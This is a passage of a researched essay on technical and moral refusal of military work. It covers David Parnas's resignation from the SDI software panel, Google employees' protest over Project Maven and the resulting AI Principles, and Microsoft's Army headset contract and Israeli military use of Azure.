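David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, was an unlikely opponent of the programme. He had advised the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972, held secret clearances and spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft. In 1985 the SDI office asked him to join its computing panel, later known as the Eastport Study Group, at $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* described his resignation as the first known by a scientist the office had hired.

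With his letter Parnas sent eight short essays, which he then published. His conclusions, wrote Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, were "not based on political or policy judgments", and he had never objected to defence work as such. He took Reagan's goal literally. If a country is to treat nuclear weapons as obsolete, it needs extremely high confidence that the shield will work when an attack comes. His case that nobody could have such confidence runs roughly as follows:

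1. In most older kinds of engineering, a small change in conditions produces a small change in the result, so a limited number of tests tells engineers a good deal about the cases they did not test. Software does not behave like this. A single mistake can cause a complete failure in one unusual situation, and a large program can get into far too many situations for anyone to check each one.
2. Programmers therefore make software reliable by trial and error. They test it in realistic conditions, let people use it, and fix what goes wrong. Even after long flight tests, bugs in aircraft software still turn up in battle.
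3. Nobody can stage a realistic nuclear attack in order to test the shield.
4. Programmers have to write software that aims weapons around assumptions about the targets. Here the attacker chooses the targets and the decoys, and can change them on the day. The attacker may also destroy some of the shield's own computers and communication links, and nobody can predict which.
5. The war would be over in 30 to 90 minutes, which leaves no time for repairs. In Vietnam, by contrast, programmers corrected software in the field, and left their debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers.
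6. The largest program anyone had ever attempted would therefore have to work the first time, and nobody could know beforehand whether it would.

Parnas rejected the idea of proving mathematically that the program was correct. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. That limit no longer holds, but his other objection does not depend on size. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the written statement of what it should do. If the specification describes the wrong decoys, a program can be proved correct and still fail. He also dismissed the AI of the time, programs built from human experts' rules of thumb, because nobody could tell when they would fail. He doubted, too, that any human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

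Parnas argued that nobody could have good grounds for believing the shield would work. This is a narrower claim than saying the shield would fail, and it is much harder to answer.

### The replies

The SDI office first answered through a Commander Offutt, who told The New York Times that SDI was a research programme and that simulation could test the system (*Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, 1985). Simulation can find mistakes, but the people who write a simulated attack have to guess what the attacker will do, and they may make the same wrong guesses as the people who wrote the software.

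The remaining members of the panel gave a more serious reply in December. They concluded that the software could be built with technology that "could be developed within the next several years". But they agreed with Parnas that the software would contain errors, that a full-scale test was impossible short of war, and that no breakthrough in programming would solve the problem. They also found that none of the contractors' designs they had seen dealt with it adequately.

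The panel pointed out that nobody had ever tested an all-out American nuclear strike either, yet planners trusted the missiles because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can estimate how a thousand would do. The panel proposed redesigning the whole shield on the same principle, as groups of satellites that would fight with little central coordination, so that engineers could test a few groups and infer how the rest would perform. It thought close coordination was worth giving up because the improvement in performance would have been only about 20%. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* similarly argued that a failure in one part of a decentralised system would not bring down the rest.

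This works only if the parts fail for separate reasons. A hundred groups of satellites running the same program could all mistake the same new decoy for a warhead, or a warhead for a decoy. According to Adams's *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, Parnas told a Senate subcommittee in December 1985 that spare parts protect against broken components but not against design flaws. The panel was aware of part of this problem and recommended research into whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes.

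Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, was more confident than the panel. He said he saw "no reason why we could not build" the software with existing technology, and asked, "How good is good enough?" The question was fair, because no weapon is perfect, but Adams calculated that if the Soviet Union fired 10,000 warheads, a shield that stopped 99.9% of them would still let ten through. Parnas replied that no system is good enough unless its users can be very sure how good it is. He and Brooks could both have been right, because Brooks was talking about whether engineers could build the system and Parnas about whether anyone could justify relying on it.

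Parnas also complained that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued. That is a reason to read their report with care, but it does not refute the report's arguments. *SDI* (1988), by Congress's technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, was the nearest thing to a neutral assessment. Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport panel, both sat on the study's advisory board. The office called dependable software a "formidable challenge" because realistic testing was so difficult, and it saw no way to ensure that the software would not fail catastrophically when first used. It did not say that the software was impossible to build, but it came close to agreeing with Parnas on the point he cared about most.

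### Moral and technical refusal

Someone who refuses on moral grounds thinks the work is wrong even if it succeeds, while someone who refuses on technical grounds thinks the sponsor's claims about the product are false. A reliable shield would have left Parnas with no objection, but it would have worried people more if they thought it would speed up the arms race or rejected weapons in space altogether. A technical refusal can therefore lose its basis if the technology improves, as could Anthropic's later argument that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

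The organisers of the pledge made both a technical and a moral argument, calling the programme "ill conceived" and "dangerous". Sheldon Glashow, a Harvard physicist, thought the idea of a foolproof shield insulted his colleagues' scientific judgment more than their moral sensibilities. Combining the two arguments probably brought in more signatures, but it also made it easier for officials to treat the signers as political opponents.

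Officials mostly answered the moral and political objections by questioning the scientists' standing to make them. George Shultz, the secretary of state, criticised eminent scientists for lending their reputations to political ideas that were "neither responsible nor particularly brilliant". Hicks suggested that critics should look elsewhere for money. Worden and his colleagues stayed away from a physicists' session on SDI in April 1986, which he said had looked like "an occasion to beat up on SDI".

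The engineers, at least, gave the technical objection a proper answer. In a memorandum of early 1986 the SDI office accepted the Eastport panel's finding that managing the battle was the "paramount strategic defense problem". But officials also lowered the goal. Worden complained of a "misconception" that SDI was meant to be a perfect defence, saying its purpose was to find a better way to deter war. The panel, too, expected early versions only to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. An unproven defence might do that, since the attacker would not know whether it worked either. But it would not make nuclear weapons obsolete, which Reagan had asked for and Parnas had said nobody could promise. When critics pressed the panel about the system's purpose, Cohen and Seitz replied in *Star Wars Software* that proposing national policy was not their job.

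Several people had also defended the programme to Parnas in private, saying they knew the software could not be built but the money would pay for some good research. He pointed out that Americans were paying because someone had given them hope of a shield, and asked whether it was honest to take their money on those terms. In 1985 he left the question open, saying he was no expert on morals, but in 1988 he titled an essay about his resignation *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility*.

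## Google and Project Maven, 2018

Unlike the physicists who knew what they were refusing when they turned down SDI money, many Google employees did not know that their company was working on Project Maven until late February 2018, when a discussion on an internal mailing list spread through the company. Google had signed the contract about five months earlier.

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse surveillance images. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, launched it in April 2017. It began with drone video, because drones were collecting far more than analysts could watch. The Pentagon wanted software that would find and label objects such as cars, buildings and people, in as many as 38 categories, and help it track individuals as they came and went. Analysts would then review what the software flagged. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*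 (Conger and Cameron, 6 March 2018) gave the first public account of Google's role. By then, the Pentagon had announced that analysts were using Maven for drone strikes against the Islamic State (ISIS), according to The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018).

### What Google supplied

Google signed its Project Maven contract in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Virginia, rather than directly with the Pentagon. This kept Google's name out of public view. When reporters asked, a spokesperson said Google was providing "open source TensorFlow APIs". TensorFlow is Google's free toolkit for building machine-learning systems, and the APIs are the rules other programs follow to use it.

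A toolkit cannot recognise a truck until someone trains a model on labelled images. Someone also has to test the model on real footage and build the screen where an analyst sees the results. Google's engineers did much of this work, according to an internal timeline described in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). In October 2017 a team from Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing, visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would start testing the product in June 2018. The engineers kept improving the product and its user interface with the military. They concentrated on detecting and classifying objects, with limited tracking, and were considering "more challenging use-cases".

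The size of the team is uncertain. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Maven, met 50 people working on the project at a Google lab. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) reports at least ten employees, based on emails that Gizmodo had obtained. The larger number may include people who worked on the project only part of the time.

Quartz, drawing on the same emails, reported that Google had also pitched a more ambitious product, a surveillance tool resembling Google Earth. It would let an analyst click on a building to see everything associated with it, and monitor vehicles, people and crowds across an entire city in near real time. Neither Quartz nor Engadget reported that Google had delivered such a tool.

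### Google's statements and its emails

Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google Cloud, told a company meeting after the news broke that the contract was "only" for $9 million. But Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team had told colleagues in September 2017: "Total deal $25-$30M, $15M to Google over the next 18 months." Greene's number was false unless she meant only part of the contract, such as money already committed. Google's spokesperson declined to discuss the emails.

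Black also wrote that, as the programme grew, spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue. Her words fit the Pentagon's budget for the whole of Maven at least as well, and Google would have had to share that with other suppliers such as Amazon, which was already handling some of the computing. But Black certainly expected the deal to be worth more to Google than $15 million. She called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, a much larger market, and described the fast-tracking of Google's security certification as "priceless". Kate Conger, the Gizmodo reporter who obtained the second set of emails, told PBS News Hour that $15 million was not much money for Google, and that the idea was to get a foot in the door. Dow had also pointed to the small size of its contract, but nobody has produced evidence that it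 saw napalm as a way into bigger business.

Google's description of the product as open-source software was incomplete. TensorFlow is free, so the Pentagon was paying $15 million for engineers, whom Google did not mention in its statement. The omission mattered to the debate inside the company because it implied that the military would have the same technology whether or not Google took part.

Google's statement also said that the data were unclassified and that the software flagged images for a person to review, and nothing in the published emails contradicts either claim. Unlike its rivals, Google had no cloud product for secret data at the time, although it was seeking the authorisations it would need for more government work.

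Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, however. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* summarises one case from reporting by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars. During the American raid on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, some months after Google's contract had ended, Maven's software detected a vehicle. A ground commander then called in an attack, so a person made the decision, as Google had said a person would. A farm worker in the vehicle lost an arm, and two friends with him died. The military rejected the farm worker's claim.

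"Non-offensive uses only" is the most disputed phrase. The software marked objects in video and could not fire anything, so it was not a weapon in the narrow sense. But the phrase refers to use, and the Pentagon had said openly that analysts used Maven for drone strikes. Google's own code may have had no part in those early strikes, since the analysts at Beale were not due to start testing it until June 2018. That would make the phrase technically defensible for a few months. It was still a false description of the programme Google had joined, and the company had no power to keep it as a promise about the future. Greene came close to admitting this in June, when she wrote that "we can not control all downstream uses of our technology" (Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*).

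Greene wrote in the same post that "saving lives was the overarching intent". People outside the company can judge that claim only by the results. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia, where civilian deaths rose after the Pentagon introduced Maven. This is weak evidence against Google, because changes in American policy also contributed to the rise, Somalia is only one theatre, and the analysis covers the whole programme rather than Google's share of it. Google may also have meant saving American soldiers, not only civilians. The findings do undercut the assumption that better image analysis saves lives more or less automatically.

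### Keeping AI out of the publicity

What the emails show about secrecy is more damaging than what they show about money. On 24 September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, wrote that Maven would be "a great win". She suggested publicising it as "vanilla cloud technology", meaning storage, networks and security, and told colleagues to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". She worried that the press would accuse Google of secretly building AI weapons, and she wanted to protect the company's image as a maker of "humanistic" AI.

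Google never ran that campaign, so Li's advice did not lead to a public lie. When part of the email came out, she also said that she would not work on weaponised AI. But she had proposed leaving out any mention of the AI, which was the whole point of the contract and what employees and customers would most have wanted to know about.

Black disagreed. She warned that Google's involvement "will eventually get out", and asked, "Wouldn't it be best to have it released on our terms?" Her emails also give little reason to blame the Pentagon for the silence. Neither party could issue a press release without the other's consent, and she reported that the Pentagon would not mention Google without Google's approval. No published email shows Google asking for permission to announce the deal.

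Conger said that the executives had discussed public perception at length and ethics much less. That fairly describes the messages she had, but salespeople and press officers wrote many of them, and whoever leaked them chose which to leak. Executives may have discussed ethics elsewhere, though Greene's account suggests that they had not settled much. She wrote that Google "saw the need for a set of principles" when it first considered the contract, but it signed the contract without them.

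### The protest, February to June 2018

SiliconANGLE's *Thousands of Google employees don’t want to help Pentagon wage war* (2018) reports that as many as 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, by 4 April. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote. They asked Pichai to cancel Maven, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The Software Ethics Casebook reproduces a passage in which they added that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties". The signers rejected Dow's earlier argument that moral responsibility for a weapon lies mainly with the government that orders it. Hsu's *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract* notes that they also warned Maven would make it harder for Google to compete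 for talent.

Military work was less new for Google than many of the signers apparently assumed. The Columbia Journalism Review cites the author Yasha Levine, who says that Google had sold customised software to American intelligence agencies since 2003. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chairman, led a board that advised the Pentagon on technology.

In the second week of April, Greene told a staff meeting that Google was drafting ethical principles. She said she was sorry the company had signed the Maven contract without any, and promised it would take on no similar work until the principles existed, according to Fortune (2018). She and others also held debates with speakers for and against the project. Employees had plenty of chances to object that spring.

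About a dozen Google employees resigned in May 2018, partly over Project Maven. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some objected to any military work, and others to giving algorithms a part in potentially lethal decisions. Several said that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less interested in objections, and staff were still waiting for an ethics policy they had expected within weeks. One wrote, "I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google." They also had grievances unrelated to Maven, including Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference.

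Nearly 4,000 employees had signed the letter by then, and the count later passed 4,600, with at least 13 resignations, according to a report carried by Firstpost. Some outlets reported dozens of resignations, probably a careless misstatement of "about a dozen", the figure from reporters who had spoken to the people leaving. Many more employees did not sign. Some must have approved of the contract, and others may not have cared, but nobody seems to have asked them. More than 90 academics published a letter supporting the protesters, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*.

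The Intercept published Black's emails on 31 May. The next morning Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. According to people at the meeting, she said the backlash had been bad for the company, and that Google had pursued the deal while it was actively looking for military work. She did not say the work had been wrong. The letter, the resignations and the leak all came within two months, so it is impossible to tell which changed executives' minds, or whether any one alone would have been enough.

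The decision did not restore everyone's trust. Later in 2018, a group of employees wrote an open letter against Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China. In the letter, which the newsletter Canal Meio linked to, they wrote that many of them had joined Google believing it would put its values above its profits. After "a year of disappointments including Project Maven", they no longer believed this. This is rare direct evidence that employees' distrust over a military contract carried over to another issue. However, these employees were already protesting, and they cited Dragonfly itself and Google's "support for abusers" as well as Maven.

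### The AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018. They consist of seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and four kinds of application that the company would not "design or deploy":

- Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed it.
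- Weapons, and any other technology with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly helping someone to injure them.
- Surveillance tools that collect or use information in ways "violating internationally accepted norms".
- Technologies with a purpose that contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google added that it would keep working with armed forces in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Greene also listed productivity tools and other cloud services. The employees had asked for a ban on warfare technology, but Google banned only weapons and a few related uses, which left it free to provide most of the computing a modern army uses.

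It is unclear from the text of the Principles whether they would have ruled out Maven. The principal purpose of software that labels cars in a video is analysis, and a supporter could argue that it does not "directly" facilitate injury, because an analyst and a commander stand between the label and the missile. An opponent could reply that finding people to strike was one of the main things the Pentagon did with the results. Google evidently leaned towards the permissive reading. Greene wrote that the company would finish its remaining Maven work in a way "consistent with our AI Principles", which would have been impossible if the Principles prohibited the work. The protesters got what they wanted from Google's separate promise not to seek another Maven contract rather than from the Principles.

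The surveillance clause was even looser, since Google did not say which norms it meant. In its commentary *Google*, ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, objected that companies often gather data for ordinary reasons and governments then compel them to hand it over, a situation the clause does not address. Kelleher (2018) called the pledge vague in his headline, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

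Google alone decided how the Principles applied, through internal reviews, and one of the early cases was Maven itself. According to The Intercept (2019), senior executive Kent Walker told staff in early 2019 that another technology vendor would take over the work and that Google's reviewers had approved the arrangement. The Intercept read his email as a hedge on Google's promise to leave Maven. A company leaving completely would have had little reason to review its successor. The Principles were also easy to change. Google called them "concrete standards" but promised in the same document to adapt its approach as it learned, and it dropped the weapons and surveillance clauses in 2025.

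### The cloud contract

Google's sales team had hoped for a larger deal, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. In October 2018 Google said it would not bid. According to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, the company explained that it "couldn't be assured" that the work would fit its AI Principles and that it lacked the clearances that parts of the contract required.

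The second reason was enough on its own for Google to give up its chance at the $10 billion contract. A company that cannot meet the requirements loses little by withdrawing, whatever its principles, so the decision is much weaker evidence of Google's sincerity than the size of the contract suggests. The two reasons may also be connected. Black had described the Pentagon as speeding up Google's certification while the Maven work was going well, and leaving Maven probably did not help. If so, Google did lose something by its decision, but how much is unknown.

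### The case against leaving

According to Conger and Cameron, Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven, told a 2017 conference that the United States was in an AI arms race and that the Pentagon could not build the system it needed without commercial partners. On this view, a company that withdraws its engineers leaves its own country's forces worse equipped than they could be.

NextDraft's *Armed Force Quit* quotes a related argument from Jennifer Pahlka of Code for America, which works to improve government technology: "Having poor tools doesn't make us fight less; it makes us fight badly." Elected leaders decide whether to fight, and engineers who refuse to help do not change that decision. Their refusal only leaves analysts with worse software, which makes them more likely to mistake a farm truck for an armed one and endanger the farmer.

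Pahlka's argument assumes that the software makes strikes more discriminating and that good tools do not lead to more fighting. Shabibi's findings from Somalia give some reason to doubt the first assumption. The second could be wrong if finding possible targets faster leads commanders to strike more often, which could increase the total harm even if each strike is more accurate. A review in Lawfare of Katrina Manson's 2026 history of Maven describes early mishaps against Somali militants but also "genuine contributions in defense of Ukraine". Someone who thinks those contributions were worthwhile has a reason to regret that some of Google's engineers stayed away.

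Google's departure did not stop the programme. Palantir, a data-analysis company that has always been willing to do military work, took over, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that the company won a five-year contract in 2024 to extend its Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five of the American military's major commands. The system is now in use in all of them, The Wire China reports. Another supplier stepped in, as happened after Anthropic's exclusion in 2026, and outsiders cannot tell whether the replacement was less careful.

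Outsiders also came to know less about Maven. Soon after the controversy, the Pentagon exempted the programme from freedom-of-information requests, and its budget is classified. Critics of the protest could count this secrecy among its harms, though the Pentagon chose it, and Google had also chosen secrecy earlier. The letter's signers did not ask for Maven to end, but they succeeded in their narrower aim of getting Google out of it.

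### Limits on internal organising

The protest grew because Google's employees could easily find one another. News of Maven spread on a mailing list, thousands of people signed an internal letter, and those who resigned collected their reasons in a document that colleagues could read. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, believes that management responded to this organizing. She told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that Google "started to crack down on internal communication". She said it shut down its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, and that "it is harder to organize internally now".

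Laura Nolan's account is plausible, but it comes from one person who left in protest, and she may know about some of the later changes only from former colleagues. Google did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The company could have closed these channels for other reasons, such as stopping leaks like the ones that had just embarrassed it. Nolan also named other causes of the staff's weaker position, such as layoffs and executives' hope that AI might replace engineers.

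The effect on safety is harder to trace. Engineers may use the same mailing list to ask about a drone contract and to ask whether anyone else has seen a model fail in some odd way. Fewer petitions need not mean fewer safety reports, since Google could have closed the list and kept a good formal system for reporting hazards. But most employees learned about Maven through informal talk, after the company's formal process had approved the contract without an ethics policy in place.

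## Microsoft's work for the US Army and the Israeli military, 2018–2025

In October 2018, the month Google withdrew from the JEDI cloud competition, Microsoft told its staff that it wanted the contract. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Brad Smith, the president, took questions at a staff meeting. The next day Smith set out their position in Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018). He made three commitments:

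1. Microsoft would give the American armed forces access to the best technology it creates.
2. It would speak up, through "civic and democratic processes", about how armed forces should use AI.
3. Employees who did not want to work on a project could look for another job inside the company, with help from its personnel department.

Smith defended the first commitment much as Dow had defended napalm, by pointing out that civilian authorities control the military. Dow had claimed no say over how the military used its product, but Smith wanted one, and he argued that a company that leaves the market has less chance to shape the rules. "We think we'll be more persuasive if we're engaged," he said a few days later in an interview quoted in *Microsoft President* (Versano and Heath, 2018).

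Outsiders could test that claim by looking for a military decision that changed because Microsoft was a supplier. MeriTalk's *Microsoft pledges proactive engagement on ethical AI use* noted that Smith didn't name any policy he wanted, which makes the test harder. MSPoweruser's *Despite employee objections, Microsoft confirm they will provide the US Military* reports that he promised the military "all the technology we create. Full stop." at the Reagan National Defense Forum. Microsoft could still try to persuade the military after that, but Smith had given up some of his bargaining power by promising not to withhold anything.

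### The Army headset

In November 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a $479 million contract for prototypes of the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a soldier's version of HoloLens, the headset that lays computer graphics over the wearer's view. CNN (2019) reported that the Army wanted IVAS to combine night vision, communication, targeting and threat recognition, and could eventually order more than 100,000 headsets. According to the procurement documents, the system would provide "increased lethality".

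Three months later a group of employees wrote to Nadella and Smith. They argued that Microsoft had licensed technology to the military before, but "it has never crossed the line into weapons development". They asked the company to cancel the contract, stop all weapons work and appoint an outside ethics board with power to enforce a published policy. They called Microsoft's existing internal review process for AI ethics opaque. Axios' *Microsoft workers again upset about US military work* (2019) printed the full letter and reported that more than 50 people were behind it, all anonymous. Organisers soon claimed over 100 signatures. Microsoft employed well over 100,000 people, so the protest was far smaller than Google's, although some sympathisers may have been afraid to sign.

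Nadella responded on 25 February, telling CNN at a trade fair in Barcelona that Microsoft had made a "principled decision" not to "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". He added that the matter did not depend on whether 50 or 100,000 people in a company objected.

The two sides largely agreed on the facts. Microsoft did not hide the headset's military purpose, and the Army spoke publicly about lethality. Nadella said the company had been "very transparent", which was mostly fair, and certainly fairer than the same claim would have been from Google's executives the year before. But Smith's post had mentioned JEDI and not the headset. Engineers who had built HoloLens for surgeons, architects and gamers learned only afterwards that they had also been working on equipment for infantry.

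The Army went ahead with the headset, and in 2021 Microsoft won a production contract worth up to $22 billion. The program then ran into delays, hardware problems, objections in Congress and complaints from soldiers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft hands over US Army's IVAS program to Anduril*. Some soldiers reported eyestrain and nausea. In February 2025 Microsoft asked to pass the contract to Anduril, a weapons company, and the Army agreed in April. By then the Army had decided not to test, produce or field any version of the headset in future, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, an assessment by DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. Seck (2026) reports in *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* that the Army had spent nearly $2 billion and will put 10,000 sets into storage.

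Microsoft gave up the contract six years after the letter, apparently for unrelated reasons. The programme's failure weakens the assumption that soldiers would have lost something if Microsoft had refused the contract, but it is not evidence of bad faith, since weapons programmes often fail. There is no public sign that Microsoft used its place in the programme to change how the Army planned to use the headset.

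### The offer to move objectors

In his third commitment, Smith wrote that Microsoft supports "talent mobility" and often has open jobs, but he did not promise anyone a transfer or a right to refuse an assignment. Google DeepMind's British staff would demand a right to refuse in 2026. There seem to be no public figures on how many employees asked to leave military projects, how many succeeded or how this affected their careers. There is also no well-documented case of Microsoft turning down such a request.

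The letter's signers had a more basic objection, that "workers are not properly informed of the use of their work". Employees can ask to leave a project only if they know what it is for. Many HoloLens engineers had finished their part before the Army contract existed, and transferring afterwards could not remove their work from the headset.

The handover to Anduril was a harder test of Microsoft's promise. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said beforehand that Microsoft would transfer "employees, hardware, IP, facilities, everything", Breaking Defense reported. Anyone still on the headset team in 2025 knew that soldiers were the customers, but some may have been willing to build it at Microsoft and unwilling to join a weapons company. The best evidence that Microsoft kept its promise would be that it offered those people other jobs, but neither Luckey's remark nor Microsoft's confirmation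 of the transfer shows whether it did.

### "No evidence" of harm in Gaza

Microsoft also sold cloud computing and AI to Israel's defence ministry. In February 2025 the Associated Press found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had "skyrocketed" after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, according to its later article *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*. Employees had been protesting against the work for at least a year, some of them in a group called No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud platform.

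Microsoft (2025) replied on 15 May, confirming that it supplied the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation. It said it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm, which it did not name. It said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to "target or harm people" in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms of service.

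In the same statement, Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or see into the Israeli government's main cloud, which other companies supplied. The reviews had covered neither. Microsoft deserves some credit for disclosing these limits, because a finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the search behind it. But it did not disclose that it does not look at what customers store on Azure, which turned out to be the most important limit. Readers could reasonably but wrongly assume that Microsoft had been able to check what the Israeli military kept there.

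### The stored phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets published an investigation of Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the American National Security Agency. It drew on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked Microsoft documents obtained by the Guardian. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit was storing recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank in a separate area of Azure. Its own servers had been able to hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, and it aimed to use Azure to store "a million calls an hour".

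The arrangement began with a meeting in late 2021 between Nadella and Yossi Sariel, who then led the unit. Microsoft expected it to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Three Israeli intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Another officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank but didn't have a good enough reason, it looked in the recordings for an excuse.

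The leaked documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. The Guardian's reporters later put the intercepted calls at up to 8,000 terabytes (Davies and Abraham 2025, in *Big Tech and Military*).

Several people in the unit defended the system, saying it had saved Israeli lives, and one said it was reassuring to know that it would pick up a caller who talked of becoming a martyr. Sariel's interest in mass surveillance went back to 2015, when Palestinians with no record carried out a wave of stabbings that the intelligence services had been unable to predict. The military first told the reporters that it worked with civilian companies under "legally supervised agreements" and in accordance with international law. After publication, it denied that Microsoft was or had been "working with"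 it to store or process data. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold the ministry cloud services, unless the military meant "working with" very narrowly.

Microsoft told the reporters that it had not known about the surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. It said Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, and later that nobody had told him what kind of data the unit meant to store, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*. One intelligence source doubted that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were unaware. The source said the unit had told them that it was running out of space and that the data were audio files, and "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". One anonymous source's inference does not establish what the managers knew, but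 Microsoft engineers were in daily contact with the unit, and some had served in it.

### What Microsoft could see

Nine days after the Guardian published its report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run a second review. On 25 September Smith told employees that the company had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. He wrote that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the report, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands (Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). AP described this as a finding that the products were helping to carry out mass surveillance, but Smith never wrote that the ministry had broken the rules.

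The reviewers read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the ministry's files. The company had a serious reason not to open them, since a supplier that reads one government's files to check for abuse could also read a hospital's or a newspaper's. Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

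Smith's explanation is true but incomplete. Microsoft could not see what the files contained and had to learn it from Israeli intelligence officers, through journalists. But the evidence Smith cited in September came from Microsoft's own records, and at least some of it probably existed in May, when the first reviewers reported finding nothing. The company said in August that the Guardian had made "additional and precise allegations", so the second group of reviewers knew where to look. The Guardian had also relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents, so some of what Smith learned from the newspaper originally came from his own company.

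Microsoft may have been honest when it said its first review found "no evidence", but the statement was a poor guide to what was going on, and the company had published it to answer employees who suspected otherwise. Whether Microsoft's services helped to kill people in Gaza remains disputed. The company has not confirmed what the intelligence sources said about airstrikes, and its decision in September concerned surveillance.

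Microsoft had promised to publish the facts Covington established. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, added almost nothing to Smith's message. Microsoft wrote that the findings "remain the same", but did not explain which parts of the Guardian's report they supported or what Microsoft's staff in Israel had known.

### The terms that let Microsoft act

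The ministry had bought Microsoft's services under a standard commercial contract, so the company's ordinary terms applied. In May, Microsoft had cited a rule against using its cloud or AI in any way that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Read literally, that rule would forbid much of what any army does, but Microsoft evidently did not read it that way. In August and September it relied on a narrower ban on the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied, and did not publish the ministry's reply.

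If Microsoft had agreed to an any-lawful-use clause, it would have had to contest the Israeli military's claim that it acts lawfully, perhaps in court, before it could cut off any services. Under its own terms, Microsoft only had to conclude that the ministry might be using its services for mass surveillance. In May 2026, Microsoft became one of eight companies supplying the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use". The full agreements are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance applies there.

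### Did Microsoft influence how Israel used its technology?

There is no sign that Microsoft influenced how Unit 8200 used Azure for more than three years after the 2021 meeting. Microsoft could hardly have argued against a use it says it did not know about. When it finally acted, it withdrew part of its service, although Smith had argued in 2018 that companies lose influence when they withdraw.

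Microsoft's withdrawal did not end the surveillance. Davies and Abraham reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, several weeks before Microsoft disabled anything. Press reports suggested the recordings were going to a rival cloud company. The ministry lost some time and money, and Microsoft stopped taking part. Other customers may also have become more cautious. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the decision as a strong signal, but asked Microsoft to investigate all its sales of surveillance and AI technology to Israel.

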